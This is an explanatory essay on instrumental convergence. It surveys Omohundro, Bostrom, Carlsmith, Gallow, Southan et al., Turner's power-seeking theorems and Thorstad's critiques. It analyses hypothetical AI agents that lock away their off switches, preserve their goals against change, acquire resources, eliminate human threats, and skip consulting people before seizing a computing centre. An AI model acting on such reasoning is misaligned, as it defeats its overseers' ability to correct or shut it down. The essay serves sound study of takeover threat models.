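# Objections that realistic goals do not converge on acquiring power

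## The claim that most goals favour power, and why it matters for asking

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals make the same instrumental goals worth pursuing. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final one. If someone saves money to see the northern lights, seeing them is the final goal and having the money is an instrumental one. The claim matters for advanced artificial intelligence because the shared instrumental goals include staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping others from interfering. Together these amount to power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. If almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to acquire power, its designers cannot make it safe just by choosing a goal that sounds harmless.

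A machine that is unsure what it should value could ask a person before it acts. But if acquiring power is the better choice on every view it takes seriously, no answer can change what it does, so it has no reason to ask. The objections to convergence therefore bear on whether an unsure machine would consult anyone, as well as on how a machine with a definite goal would behave.

### The chess robot and the drives

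The argument usually relies on expected utility, the standard measure in economics for choices with uncertain results. A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the act is to lead to each one. On this account, a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

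Suppose a robot's utility function gives one point for each game of chess it plays. If the robot leaves its off switch exposed, there is an even chance that someone turns it off before it plays any games, and otherwise it plays a thousand. If it locks the switch away, it is certain to play a thousand. Locking the switch away therefore raises its expected utility from 500 to 1,000. The utility function gives no points for survival, so the robot has reason to protect itself only because it can't play chess when it is off.

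The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) later reduced each drive to a conditional of the same form: if the goal is to play good chess, and something else leads to more or better chess, then pursue that too. For a chess robot, that could mean staying switched on, gaining resources, improving its algorithms or copying itself. It could also mean keeping its goal, since a robot that stops caring about chess will play less of it. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) describes a robot that resists a change to its utility function which would make it play checkers as well.

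Omohundro argues that the conditionals stay true if chess is replaced with nearly any other goal. He said in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that almost everything an agent could want to do requires space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). An agent has no built-in concern for whoever loses these resources.

Omohundro argues that a machine will come to behave like an expected-utility maximiser because any other behaviour is exploitable. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up fuel for no gain, and a self-improving machine would notice such flaws and remove them. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The theorem behind it shows that an agent with incoherent preferences can lose assets for nothing. As *AI prediction case study 5*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out, this does not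 directly imply that a machine will be driven to become coherent. An agent that never meets anyone able to exploit it may lose very little. But the convergence argument does not need perfect coherence, only agents that plan and are reasonably good at spotting what would help their plans.

### Bostrom's version, and the best informal case

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its name and its most cited wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system might want nothing except further decimals of pi. This seems to make its behaviour unpredictable, but the instrumental convergence thesis makes it somewhat more predictable. Bostrom holds that certain instrumental values would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of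 final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five he lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

Most items on the list contribute to power, but power itself is not on it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, focuses on power itself. He hypothesises that strategic, intelligent agents that plan in suitable ways will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power, because it helps them pursue their objectives. He also tries to avoid relying on models of utility maximisation, so the doubt about coherence applies less to his version.

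The informal case is most persuasive when Bostrom applies it to goals that seem to need very little. An agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still turn distant matter into computers that work out better ways of arranging the planet, or into defences around it. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips cannot be completely certain, after making them, that it counted correctly or that each clip meets the specification. It can therefore raise its expected utility slightly by checking, and then by checking again with better instruments. Each round of checks is worth less than the one before but still worth something, and a maximiser continues for as long as no alternative scores higher.

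These cases depend on resources being easy to acquire, and Bostrom gives a reason why they might become so. Once someone can build a self-reproducing space probe, a single launch would open up a large part of the observable universe. Acquiring those resources would then take so little effort that even a marginal benefit would justify it.

A similar argument applies to freedom from interference. Other agents may switch a machine off, take its resources or rewrite its goals, and almost any long-term plan goes better if they cannot. Bostrom therefore thinks a system whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals. It would not need to bear people ill will to see them as a threat, since they could get in its way, and they are also made of matter it could use.

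Omohundro and Bostrom both claim that a wide range of goals favour power in a wide range of circumstances, but they allow exceptions. Omohundro sets aside "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worth the resources it takes for an agent that faces rivals of similar power or lacks the technology to gather resources efficiently. These exceptions matter a good deal for asking.

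### An agent that doubts its own goals

The chess robot is a settled agent, meaning it treats its final goal as known and not open to correction. It may have questions about the world, such as where to find an opponent or how to improve its endgame, but not about whether chess is the right thing to care about. It sees a person who tries to change its mind about that as a threat to future chess.

An uncertain agent spreads probability over several candidate utility functions and can learn which of them is right. People are often in a similar position. Bostrom suggests that we let our goals drift partly because we do not know precisely what they are, and that we want our beliefs about them to improve as we learn more about ourselves. An uncertain agent can treat a correction from a human as evidence about which utility function is right.

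Whether it would go looking for that evidence is a separate matter. The value of asking is the expected gain from hearing an answer before choosing, compared with choosing now. In the formal models that Bostrom summarises, information has value only through the decisions it improves. Information that an agent knows will never affect any of its decisions is worth exactly zero to it. (The models assume that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents cannot read the agent's mind.)

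Suppose an agent can take control of a large computing centre or leave it alone. It has three hypotheses about what it should value, which it considers equally likely: curing diseases, proving theorems, or protecting a certain forest. Taking the centre gains 10 units of value over leaving it if curing diseases matters, and 6 if proving theorems does. If protecting the forest matters, the gain is only 2, from better monitoring of fires. The agent can ask someone who knows which hypothesis is correct.

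If the agent acquires the centre without asking, its expected gain is the average of 10, 6 and 2, which is 6. If it asks first, it acquires the centre whatever the answer, gaining 10 on hearing "diseases", 6 on hearing "theorems" and 2 on hearing "the forest". Its expected gain before it hears the answer is still 6, so the value of asking is zero. If the conversation causes a delay that reduces the gain by even a tenth of a unit, the agent does better not to ask.

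Changing the probabilities does not make the question useful. If the agent is 98 per cent confident in the forest and gives each of the others 1 per cent, its expected gain falls to 2.12 whether or not it asks. A less reliable adviser makes no difference either. An unreliable answer can only shift the agent's confidence among the hypotheses, and every weighted average of 10, 6 and 2 lies between 2 and 10, so acquiring is always the better choice.

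This agent does not know whether its purpose is medicine, mathematics or conservation, and the computing centre's value differs by a factor of five across these hypotheses. The agent still has no reason to ask, because acquiring the centre is better than not acquiring it under every hypothesis. Uncertainty about values therefore gives an agent a reason to consult someone only when it makes the agent unsure which option is best.

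Two qualifications apply even here. First, once the agent controls the centre it must decide what to run on the machines, and the answer matters a great deal for that decision. The example shows that the agent has no reason to ask *before* it acquires the centre, so long as it can ask just as easily afterwards, but the centre's owners would want it to ask first. Second, the result holds only if every hypothesis to which the agent gives some probability favours acquiring the centre. If even one favours leaving it alone, a free, truthful answer could change the agent's choice. Convergence across most goals would make such hypotheses rare without ruling them out.

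### Whose ignorance

Our uncertainty about what an agent wants is easy to confuse with the agent's own uncertainty about what it should value, because the same mathematics describes both.

The literature on convergence is nearly all about our uncertainty over what an agent wants, rather than the agent's own uncertainty. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent named Sia whose desires we don't know. Gallow assigns probabilities to everything she might want and calls the result "our probability distribution over Sia's desires". Sia has a definite set of desires and no doubts about what they are. She chooses whatever serves them best, while we try to predict what that will be.

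Even careful writers can confuse the two readings. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain class of decision problems, states that leave more options open give an agent more power under most ways of assigning rewards. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) sets out this theorem, attributing the probabilities over reward functions to the agent in one place and describing them as probabilities that "we might have" in another. Whose probabilities they are makes no difference to the proof, but it matters for predicting behaviour.

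Changing one number in the example shows how much. Suppose that running the computing centre would drain the river that feeds the forest, so that acquiring the centre loses 4 units on the forest hypothesis. If the three hypotheses are our guesses about a settled agent, we should expect it to take the centre with a probability of two in three. We should not expect it to ask about its goal, since it already knows which of the three it has. If the hypotheses are instead the doubts of one uncertain agent, its expected gain from taking the centre is 4 units, the average of 10, 6 and minus 4, so it will certainly take the centre if it has to choose at once. If it can ask about its goal first, it has a reason to, because one of the possible answers would stop it from taking the centre.

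A finding about an outsider's ignorance of an agent's desires does not automatically apply to an agent's own uncertainty. Gallow samples desires at random to represent how little an outsider can assume about an agent whose desires nobody designed. An uncertain agent gets its hypotheses from training, instructions or observation of people, so they may be a handful of fairly similar human aims rather than anything like a random sample. Even if an objection defeats the claim about most *possible* goals, an agent's own few hypotheses could still all favour acquiring power.

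### The objections

Four objections to the convergence claim concern what an agent with unknown goals would do. Gallow argues that an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires is as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse. Thorstad argues that the formal theorems, even where mathematically sound, do not show that agents would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. Both hold that power can be useful to have but not worth seeking, because pursuing it may mean giving up other things the agent values. Gallow adds that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's own ends effectively, what counts as power depends on those ends, so someone who does not know an agent's goals does not know what would count as power for it.

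## Randomly drawn desires favour no single act over another

Gallow asks whether Bostrom's convergence claim is true if we accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If we can't infer what a machine wants from its intelligence, and nobody has designed its desires, then we should treat those desires as a random draw from everything it could want. Gallow thinks it fair to question this step, since a machine trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any one of the alternatives. But he grants it for the sake of argument and works out what a rational agent with randomly drawn desires would choose.

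He counts an act as convergent if Sia, his superintelligent agent, has a better than 1 in n chance of choosing it from a menu of n acts. With ten acts, an 11 per cent chance would be enough. He concludes that survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology and resources do not in general meet even this low standard.

### Small worlds and grand worlds

Sia's desires assign a number to every way things could turn out, from the beginning of history to the end. Gallow calls each of these a world. An act makes some worlds more probable than others, and those probabilities are the weights in its expected utility. (Philosophers disagree about whether the probabilities should reflect what an act would cause or what choosing it would be evidence for. Gallow's results hold either way.)

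Two different acts can lead to the same world in a small-world decision, but not in a grand-world decision, where the description of each world includes which act Sia chose, and she may have desires about that too. Suppose each world has one act certain to bring it about, and Sia also has an uncertain act that might bring about any of them. In the small-world version, no desires make the uncertain act better than all the others, because she can always choose the act that guarantees the world she likes best. In the grand-world version, the uncertain act could be best, because she might enjoy not knowing what will happen and only that act gives her this.

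Gallow thinks the relevant choices are grand-world ones. If Sia wants to calculate digits of pi, and could take a break to use humanity's atoms for something else, she may object to the break itself. A model that describes only the final arrangement of atoms leaves out that objection. Many formal studies of convergence, including Turner's, assume small worlds rather than grand ones.

### Mirror-image desires

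According to Gallow's Proposition 1, if two acts have different expected consequences, each is more rational than the other under infinitely many desires. For example, if Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve her mind only delays the delivery.

Proposition 2 is stronger but holds only in grand-world decisions. For every available act, infinitely many desires make that act better than all the alternatives. Some of these desires assign a high number to every world in which Sia performs the act and a low number to every other world.

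Neither result contradicts Bostrom's claim, which is only that most goals favour certain means. That claim allows infinitely many exceptions, so the dispute is about probabilities. Gallow says that Sia's desires are "sampled randomly" when our probabilities meet three conditions. The first, equal means, is that we expect every world to satisfy her desires to the same degree. The second, symmetry, is that any given world is as likely to exceed that mean by some amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. The third, independence, is that learning how much she likes some worlds doesn't change our probabilities for how much she likes the others.

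It follows that if Sia's desires are sampled randomly, they are just as likely to make act A more rational than act B as to make B more rational than A (Proposition 3). This holds for any one-off decision, however elaborate, in both small and grand worlds.

Gallow proves it with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but there is a shorter proof:

1. Take any desires Sia might have and reflect them about the mean. A world that scored 20 above the mean now scores 20 below it.
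2. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of these scores, and the weights add up to one. Reflecting every world therefore reflects every act's expected utility too.
3. So if A beat B by some margin before, B now beats A by the same margin.
4. By symmetry, each world's score is as likely as its reflection. By independence, we can multiply these probabilities together, so the whole set of desires is exactly as likely as its mirror image.
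5. Every set of desires that favours A therefore has an equally likely partner that favours B, and the two totals match.

Suppose the mean is 50 and Sia can build a data centre or write a poem. The data centre leads for certain to a world she scores at 70. The poem leads with equal probability to a world she scores at 60 or one she scores at 40. The data centre's expected utility is 70 and the poem's is 50, so she builds the data centre. Her mirror image scores the same three worlds at 30, 40 and 60. The data centre's expected utility is then 30 and the poem's is still 50, so she writes the poem. Before we know anything about what Sia wants, we should consider these two versions of her equally likely.

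If an uncertain agent's value hypotheses were drawn this way, they would often conflict over whether to build the data centre, and an answer from someone better informed could change what the agent did.

### When similar worlds have similar value

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023) online for comment, several readers objected to the independence condition. A world with 1,001 paperclips is very like a world with 1,000, so Sia probably values them about equally. One reader suggested drawing her whole utility function at random from a Gaussian process, which gives similar worlds similar utilities. Another was inclined to accept Gallow's conclusion but thought reality violated the condition so strongly that the argument did not support that conclusion.

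This is a weaker objection to Proposition 3 than it looks, because the proof above uses independence only in step 4, to show that a set of desires and its mirror image are equally likely. Any other distribution with that property gives the same result. For example, Sia's feelings about all the paperclip worlds can be correlated, and as long as she is as likely to hate paperclips as to love them, she will prefer more paperclips to fewer exactly half the time. A Gaussian process with the same mean everywhere also has this property, so Proposition 3 would still hold if that more realistic distribution replaced Gallow's.

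Randomly drawn desires do favour one act over another when the probabilities are lopsided. Suppose we think it 80 per cent likely that Sia ranks worlds higher the more diseases someone cures in them, and 20 per cent likely that she ranks them lower. Then an act that cures more diseases and changes nothing else has an 80 per cent chance of being the better one.

Equal means don't guarantee against this, even when each world's score is symmetric. Suppose Sia has one of three sets of desires, all equally likely:

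| Sia's desires | Score for little power | Score for a lot of power |
|---|---|---|
| First set | −1 | 0 |
| Second set | 0 | 1 |
| Third set | 1 | −1 |

Each column contains −1, 0 and 1, so the scores for both outcomes are symmetric about the same mean. Yet two of the three sets mildly favour power, while the third strongly disfavours it. The list lacks the mirror image of the first set, which would score little power at 1 and a lot of power at 0. Gallow's independence condition rules out patterns like this one.

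So the disagreement is about whether a desire for more of what an act produces is likelier than a desire for less of it. For machines that people build, it probably is, because people mostly want machines to produce something, such as cures, proofs or profits, and few would pay for one that tries to reduce the number of proofs. If so, such a machine is more likely than not to favour acts that yield more of the product, and the same may be true of plans that easily gather resources for producing it.

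Gallow replied to one critic of his probabilities that he had chosen the most natural distribution he could think of, given the orthogonality thesis. He said that anyone who rejects that distribution should say which one they would use to make sense of the claim that Sia's desires are *likely* to favour power. This is a fair demand of someone who argues from ignorance alone. "Most goals" means nothing until someone says how to count goals, and if an agent's intelligence is no evidence about its desires, we seem to have no reason to expect more agents to love paperclips than to hate them. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has proposed a rival definition of a random goal.

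One reader of the draft thought that the only distribution over goals that isn't arbitrary is the one our actual training methods produce. The reader compared arguments that ignore this with a misuse of the "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning. Averaged over every possible problem, no learning algorithm does better than any other. This doesn't mean that AI can't make progress, as some people conclude, because real problems have structure that some algorithms exploit much better than others. Similarly, Proposition 3 can be true of all possible desires even if we can infer little from it about the machines that people will build.

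That limits what Gallow's theorem can predict, but it weakens at least as much Bostrom's argument, which tries to predict a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

### A bias towards acts that leave less to chance

Proposition 3 compares acts two at a time. When there are three or more acts to choose from, each can have an even chance of being better than any other single act without all of them being equally likely to be the best.

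To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that Sia's score for each world follows a normal distribution, with the same mean and spread for every world. The expected utilities of her acts are then also normally distributed around that mean, but some of these distributions are wider than others. The width depends on what Gallow calls the magnitude of the act, which is the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities that the act gives to each world.

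An act with one sure outcome has a magnitude of 1. With two equally likely outcomes, the squared probabilities are 0.25 each and add up to 0.5, so the magnitude is 0.71. With three, each square is one ninth, they add up to one third, and the magnitude is 0.58. The more an act leaves to chance, the lower its magnitude. According to Proposition 4, an act's chance of being the best choice rises with its magnitude in a grand-world decision with desires sampled this way.

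If these three acts make up the whole menu, their chances work out as follows:

| Outcomes of the act | Magnitude | Chance of being the best of the three |
|---|---|---|
| One, for certain | 1 | 37.5% |
| Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 32.4% |
| Three, equally likely | 0.58 | 30.1% |

An average of several independent scores tends to land near the middle because the high and low scores cancel out. A single score lands far from the middle more often, so the act with one sure outcome is the most likely to be the best choice and also the most likely to be the worst. If Sia only takes the best act, coming last is no worse for an act than coming second.

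By Proposition 5, if Sia's desires are sampled randomly and she faces a grand-world decision with n acts, she has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of choosing any given act. That is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four. An act that could lead to almost any outcome has an expected utility very close to the mean, so she chooses it only if every other act falls below the mean. Each has an even chance of doing so, which means that with two other acts this happens a quarter of the time. The lower bound shrinks quickly as acts are added, and with ten it is only about 0.2 per cent.

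Gallow doubts that the first of his three biases, towards choices that leave less to chance, favours power. Sia can't fully predict what she will choose once she has improved her own mind, so cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance than forgoing it. If her presence in the world is novel and disruptive, keeping herself alive may also leave more to chance than shutting herself down.

A reader of the draft objected that a world without other agents would be more predictable, so the bias should favour eliminating them. Gallow answered that the bias depends on how predictable the whole of history is, given the act. Even if everything were predictable once humans had gone, a plan to eliminate them would depend at many points on how they responded. The reader replied that people often act predictably, and that a world with fewer agents would still be more controllable. Settling this disagreement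 would require knowing the plan.

Gallow also warns against confusing a bias with a prediction. Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either.

The first bias depends heavily on the independence condition. Suppose we describe Sia's one sure outcome in slightly more detail, including whether a distant coin lands heads or tails. Her act now leads to two equally likely worlds instead of one, and its magnitude falls from 1 to 0.71. If her scores for the two worlds are independent, her act is now less likely to be the best. If similar worlds have similar value, the coin makes almost no difference to her, and the act regains its advantage. The first bias therefore depends on how finely we describe outcomes that Sia may not care to distinguish.

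### A bias towards choices that lead to more choices

Resources are supposed to help an agent with later choices, which a one-off decision doesn't have. To model a sequence of decisions, Gallow has to specify how Sia treats her own future choices. A resolute agent picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, even if she would later prefer to deviate. A sophisticated agent predicts what she will want to do at each later point and chooses now accordingly. If she can bind her future self, as Ulysses did by having himself tied to the mast, she behaves like a resolute agent.

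In *Take or Wait*, Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day. She can take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Suppose there are ten prizes, and she must accept the last one if she reaches it. A resolute Sia can choose among ten plans, one for each prize. None leaves anything to chance, so each is equally likely to be the best. Nine of the ten begin with waiting, so she has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. A sophisticated Sia is just as likely to wait. She knows that waiting will get her whichever later prize she likes best, so she takes the first prize only if she prefers it to all nine others.

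This is consistent with Proposition 3, since Sia is still as likely to prefer the first prize to the seventh as the reverse. But waiting keeps nine prizes within reach, while taking one secures only that prize.

Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to distinguish a bias towards more choices from a bias towards survival. The two seem alike because Sia can make no more choices once she is dead. At each stage of the game, she can either take a safe option, which guarantees her survival and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of dying. If she pulls the trigger and survives, she faces the same choice again.

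Suppose the game allows at most ten pulls. Sia then has eleven plans, from "never pull" to "pull ten times if I live that long", and only one of them starts with the safe option. If she is resolute and equally likely to adopt any plan, she has a 10 in 11 chance of pulling the trigger at the first stage. Averaged over the eleven plans, her chance of dying is 53 per cent. A sophisticated Sia is more likely to play it safe than a resolute one, but Gallow finds that she too favours pulling the trigger.

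The result seems perverse because we assume that Sia has a reason to stay alive. In Gallow's model, a world in which she dies early gets a random score like any other. He defends this on the grounds that people can wish to die or never to have been born, so a superintelligence could in principle have such desires too. That is reasonable if we know nothing about her. But if her goal took years of work, dying in the first round would usually be a disaster, so the gun would no longer appeal to her.

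Gallow is just as cautious about whether this bias threatens humanity. Humans might cut Sia's future short, which would give her fewer choices. But other thinking agents also force decisions on her, so a future without them might contain fewer choices.

### Whole plans and first steps

The most serious objection in the comments is that, for a resolute agent, A and B in Proposition 3 are complete plans, while the convergence claim is about what good plans have in common, especially how they begin. One reader of Gallow's draft pointed out that nearly all the best plans could start with improving technology even if any two particular plans were equally likely to be preferred. The reader proposed testing instead for a better than 1 in n chance on the *first* action.

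The reader also described a case in which a thousand numbers describe the state of the world and Sia has a million steps in which to change them. She can start adjusting them straight away, by 0.01 at a time, or spend her first step on technology that lets her adjust them by 0.1. The reader thought that more control over the future would clearly be very valuable for the vast majority of random utility functions.

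Gallow wasn't confident about what Sia would do in a case like this. He saw two opposing biases. If an early action opens up more choices, more plans begin with it, but plans to gain power may also be less predictable. The reader then removed both biases by making the environment fully deterministic and keeping the number of available actions the same whether or not Sia improves her technology.

Under Gallow's conditions, Sia scores every final world independently and every plan has a certain result. Each plan is then equally likely to be the best, and no first action begins more plans than any other, so technology has no advantage. But the advantage returns if similar worlds have similar value. Suppose Sia can go straight to one of three nearly identical outcomes, or first improve her technology and then reach one of three very different ones. If she scores all six independently, her favourite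 is equally likely to be in either group. If similar outcomes have similar scores, the three nearly identical ones amount to a single draw against three. Her favourite then has a 75 per cent chance of being one that needs the technology.

For any two of the six outcomes, Sia is still equally likely to prefer either one, so Proposition 3 still holds. But it no longer supports the conclusion that improving technology has no better than even odds. Proposition 3 doesn't need the independence assumption, which hides a bias towards actions that let an agent make larger differences to the world. The ability to make larger differences is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom meant by power. However, the example assumes that improving technology uses up nothing Sia values. If it used up time or materials that Sia valued, the 75 per cent figure would fall, and Gallow's point that power can be worth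 having but not worth pursuing would apply.

### A bias towards keeping one's desires

Gallow's remaining bias, towards keeping one's present desires, confirms an item on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, a and b. She can keep her present desires until then, or replace them with desires that will certainly make her choose a. If she cares only about the prizes, keeping her desires can't hurt her. If she prefers a, she gets it either way, but if she prefers b, she gets it only by keeping her desires.

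In the grand-world version she may also care about the change itself, so there are three results to compare: changing and getting a, staying the same and getting a, and staying the same and getting b. Changing is best only if the first scores higher than both the others. Gallow concludes that she is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If all three scores come from the same distribution, changing is best one time in three, so she has a two-thirds chance of keeping her desires. As in *Take or Wait*, keeping them is more likely because it leaves her two results to choose between, while changing them leaves her one.

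Gallow expects this to apply to many other decisions, but not all. If Sia's only goal is to press a button, and pressing it rewrites her goals, she can't both pursue her goal and preserve it. He accepts that a Sia who guards her desires may resist being shut down by people who want to change them. But he doubts this makes her likely to exterminate those people, since they may be useful to her in other ways.

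The usual argument for goal preservation is more absolute. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* summarises it, an agent that aims to maximise a utility function will never knowingly do anything that changes that function.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence claim relies only on means-rationality, and they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever being means-irrational.

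Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She spends that day painting and doesn't press it. On the second day she no longer wants the wall blue, so she leaves it half finished. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, she is never irrational, because she works towards the goal for as long as she has it.

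The obvious reply is that Marian went wrong on the first day, when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall blue and knew that it would not be unless she kept wanting it. Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to throw away means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because you fail only once you no longer have the goal. A critic on LessWrong answered that Marian is irrational because she passes up a means she knows to be necessary while she still has the goal, not because she fails later.

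Which side is right depends on what rationality asks of someone with a goal. On one interpretation, known as the wide-scope view, it asks only that an agent's ends, means and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to comply: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. If Marian drops her goal at the very moment she decides against the button, she complies. (The entry adds that these ways don't all seem equally rational, and that giving up the belief looks worse than the other two.)

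The timing problem does not affect the bias that Gallow finds. In Gallow's model, which uses expected utility theory, Sia uses her present desires to evaluate whole histories, including the parts that come after she has changed. If she prefers a history in which she stays the same to one in which she changes, then changing is a mistake when she makes the choice, whatever she comes to want later.

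It would matter for an agent that judged each part of the future by the goals it would hold at that point. A commenter on Southan, Ward and Semler's paper pointed out that an agent that maximised its satisfaction by whatever standards it had at the time would want to switch at once to goals that are very easy to satisfy. In reply to a similar suggestion, Southan said that the argument doesn't depend on maximising satisfaction, only on the claim that an agent who abandons a goal is not left with any unmet goal. On that view, Sia may let her desires go even when keeping them scores higher, and we can no longer predict from her rationality which she will do.

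Even then, we might expect her to keep them. Southan conceded in the same discussion that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational, though not required. Southan also called it plausible that AI systems will have preferences that protect themselves, because humans have such preferences and current systems seem to have them to some degree. That would be a fact about how people build AI systems, and it would hold whether or not such preferences were rationally required.

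## What the power-seeking theorems leave unproved

In Gallow's *Take or Wait*, Sia probably waits on the first day because nine of the ten prizes are still to come. The best-known formal argument for instrumental convergence relies on the same kind of count. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved that in a certain class of environments, for most goals, an agent does best by keeping its options open and avoiding shutdown. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on this paper.

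### States, rewards and power

The theorem concerns Markov decision processes, the standard model of decision-making in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards by trial and error. The model has a finite list of states and a list of actions the agent can take. Each action leads to a next state with fixed probabilities that depend on the current state but not on how the agent got there. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent receives for each step it spends there. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

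The reward function is the agent's utility function in this model, and it scores states but not acts.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the most an agent could earn from there on:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount rate, R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns starting from s. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't affect. The fraction at the front turns the total into a reward per step, so it doesn't grow without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

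Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two such states, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. With three to choose from, the average is 3/4.

### Six permutations in twenty-four

There are infinitely many reward functions, so Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking one reward function at a time and counting its permutations. These are the different ways of reassigning its rewards among the states.

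Suppose a robot can shut down or stay on. If it stays on, it can go to a workshop, a greenhouse or a library, where it remains for good. It is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. The four end states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which can be assigned in 24 ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of these, and the robot shuts down. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward, and the robot stays on.

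The size of the rewards makes no difference as long as they are all different. With 0, 1, 50 and 1,000, the count is still 18 to 6. The theorem can therefore make a claim about most goals without assuming that high rewards are common or rare, because the count comes out the same way within every set of permutations. (The 2021 version guarantees only that shutdown never wins such a vote. A later paper supplied the ratio.)

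This is consistent with Gallow's Proposition 3. Shutdown scores higher than the greenhouse in half of the 24 permutations, but it scores highest overall in only six because it has three alternatives. Those six would give an uncertain agent, with all 24 permutations as its value hypotheses, a reason to ask before committing to a room.

The same reasoning applies to much larger environments, provided that the options after one choice include a relabelled copy of the options after the other. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a "game over" screen that the player can't leave, while turning the other way keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score.

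### Where the theorem does not apply

The copy has to be exact, which is a demanding condition in an environment with chance. Suppose one action leads to either of two end states with equal probability. Another lets the agent choose among several pairs of end states, with odds of 51 to 49 in each pair. The second action leaves more options open, but no relabelling of the end states turns even odds into 51 to 49, so the theorem does not apply. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for environments with chance but concede that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to meet. A critic on an online forum went further, saying that the theorems generally don't apply to such environments.

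The same critic pointed to environments with cycles, where a robot that patrols a loop of states forever earns the average of their rewards. Relabelling the states in a two-state loop cannot turn it into a three-state loop.

Reversible actions are a separate problem. The theorem about shutdown describes where agents end up, and Turner and colleagues warn that it doesn't describe how they get there. Most reward functions would not have a robot stand forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, but it might still walk across that spot. Shutdown is different because, in the model, the robot can't come back from it. The theorem is therefore a better guide to shutdown than to money or equipment, which an agent can often give up and regain. The critic accepted that the theorems prove something useful, but he complained that a reader must work through about twenty definitions to find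 out what it is.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that agents head for wherever they would have the most power. Turner suggested something close to this about an early version, but withdrew it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the problem. For example, suppose a student can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. She can also go to college after trade school. Starting at trade school keeps all three careers open, so it gives her more power. But if each career is equally likely to be her favourite, she goes straight to college two times in three, since trade school would only delay her. Turner and colleagues prove the general point with a small environment in which one state has a power of 3/4 and another 2/3, yet moving to the more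 powerful one is optimal with probability only 1/3.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity

Thorstad argues that even if all the theorem's conditions held, it would give no reason to think a machine would try to take over. The argument for catastrophic risk requires many agents to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help them, or that they would pursue some of it, is not enough. The theorem is about agents staying switched on, which Thorstad thinks belongs to a later stage of the argument. It helps explain why we might not be able to switch off a machine that was already trying to take over.

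Extrapolating from their results, Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of any other agents around. They also say that they don't yet formally understand when, or whether, agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others.

Thorstad considers the defence that an agent that wants to keep its options open might take all the resources it can and stop people from using theirs to get in its way. He answers with Gallow's point that a world without people may offer fewer options, and adds that an agent can value its options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. The theorem's use of the word "power" doesn't support the conjecture either. In Turner's sense, an agent has power when it is well placed to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense.

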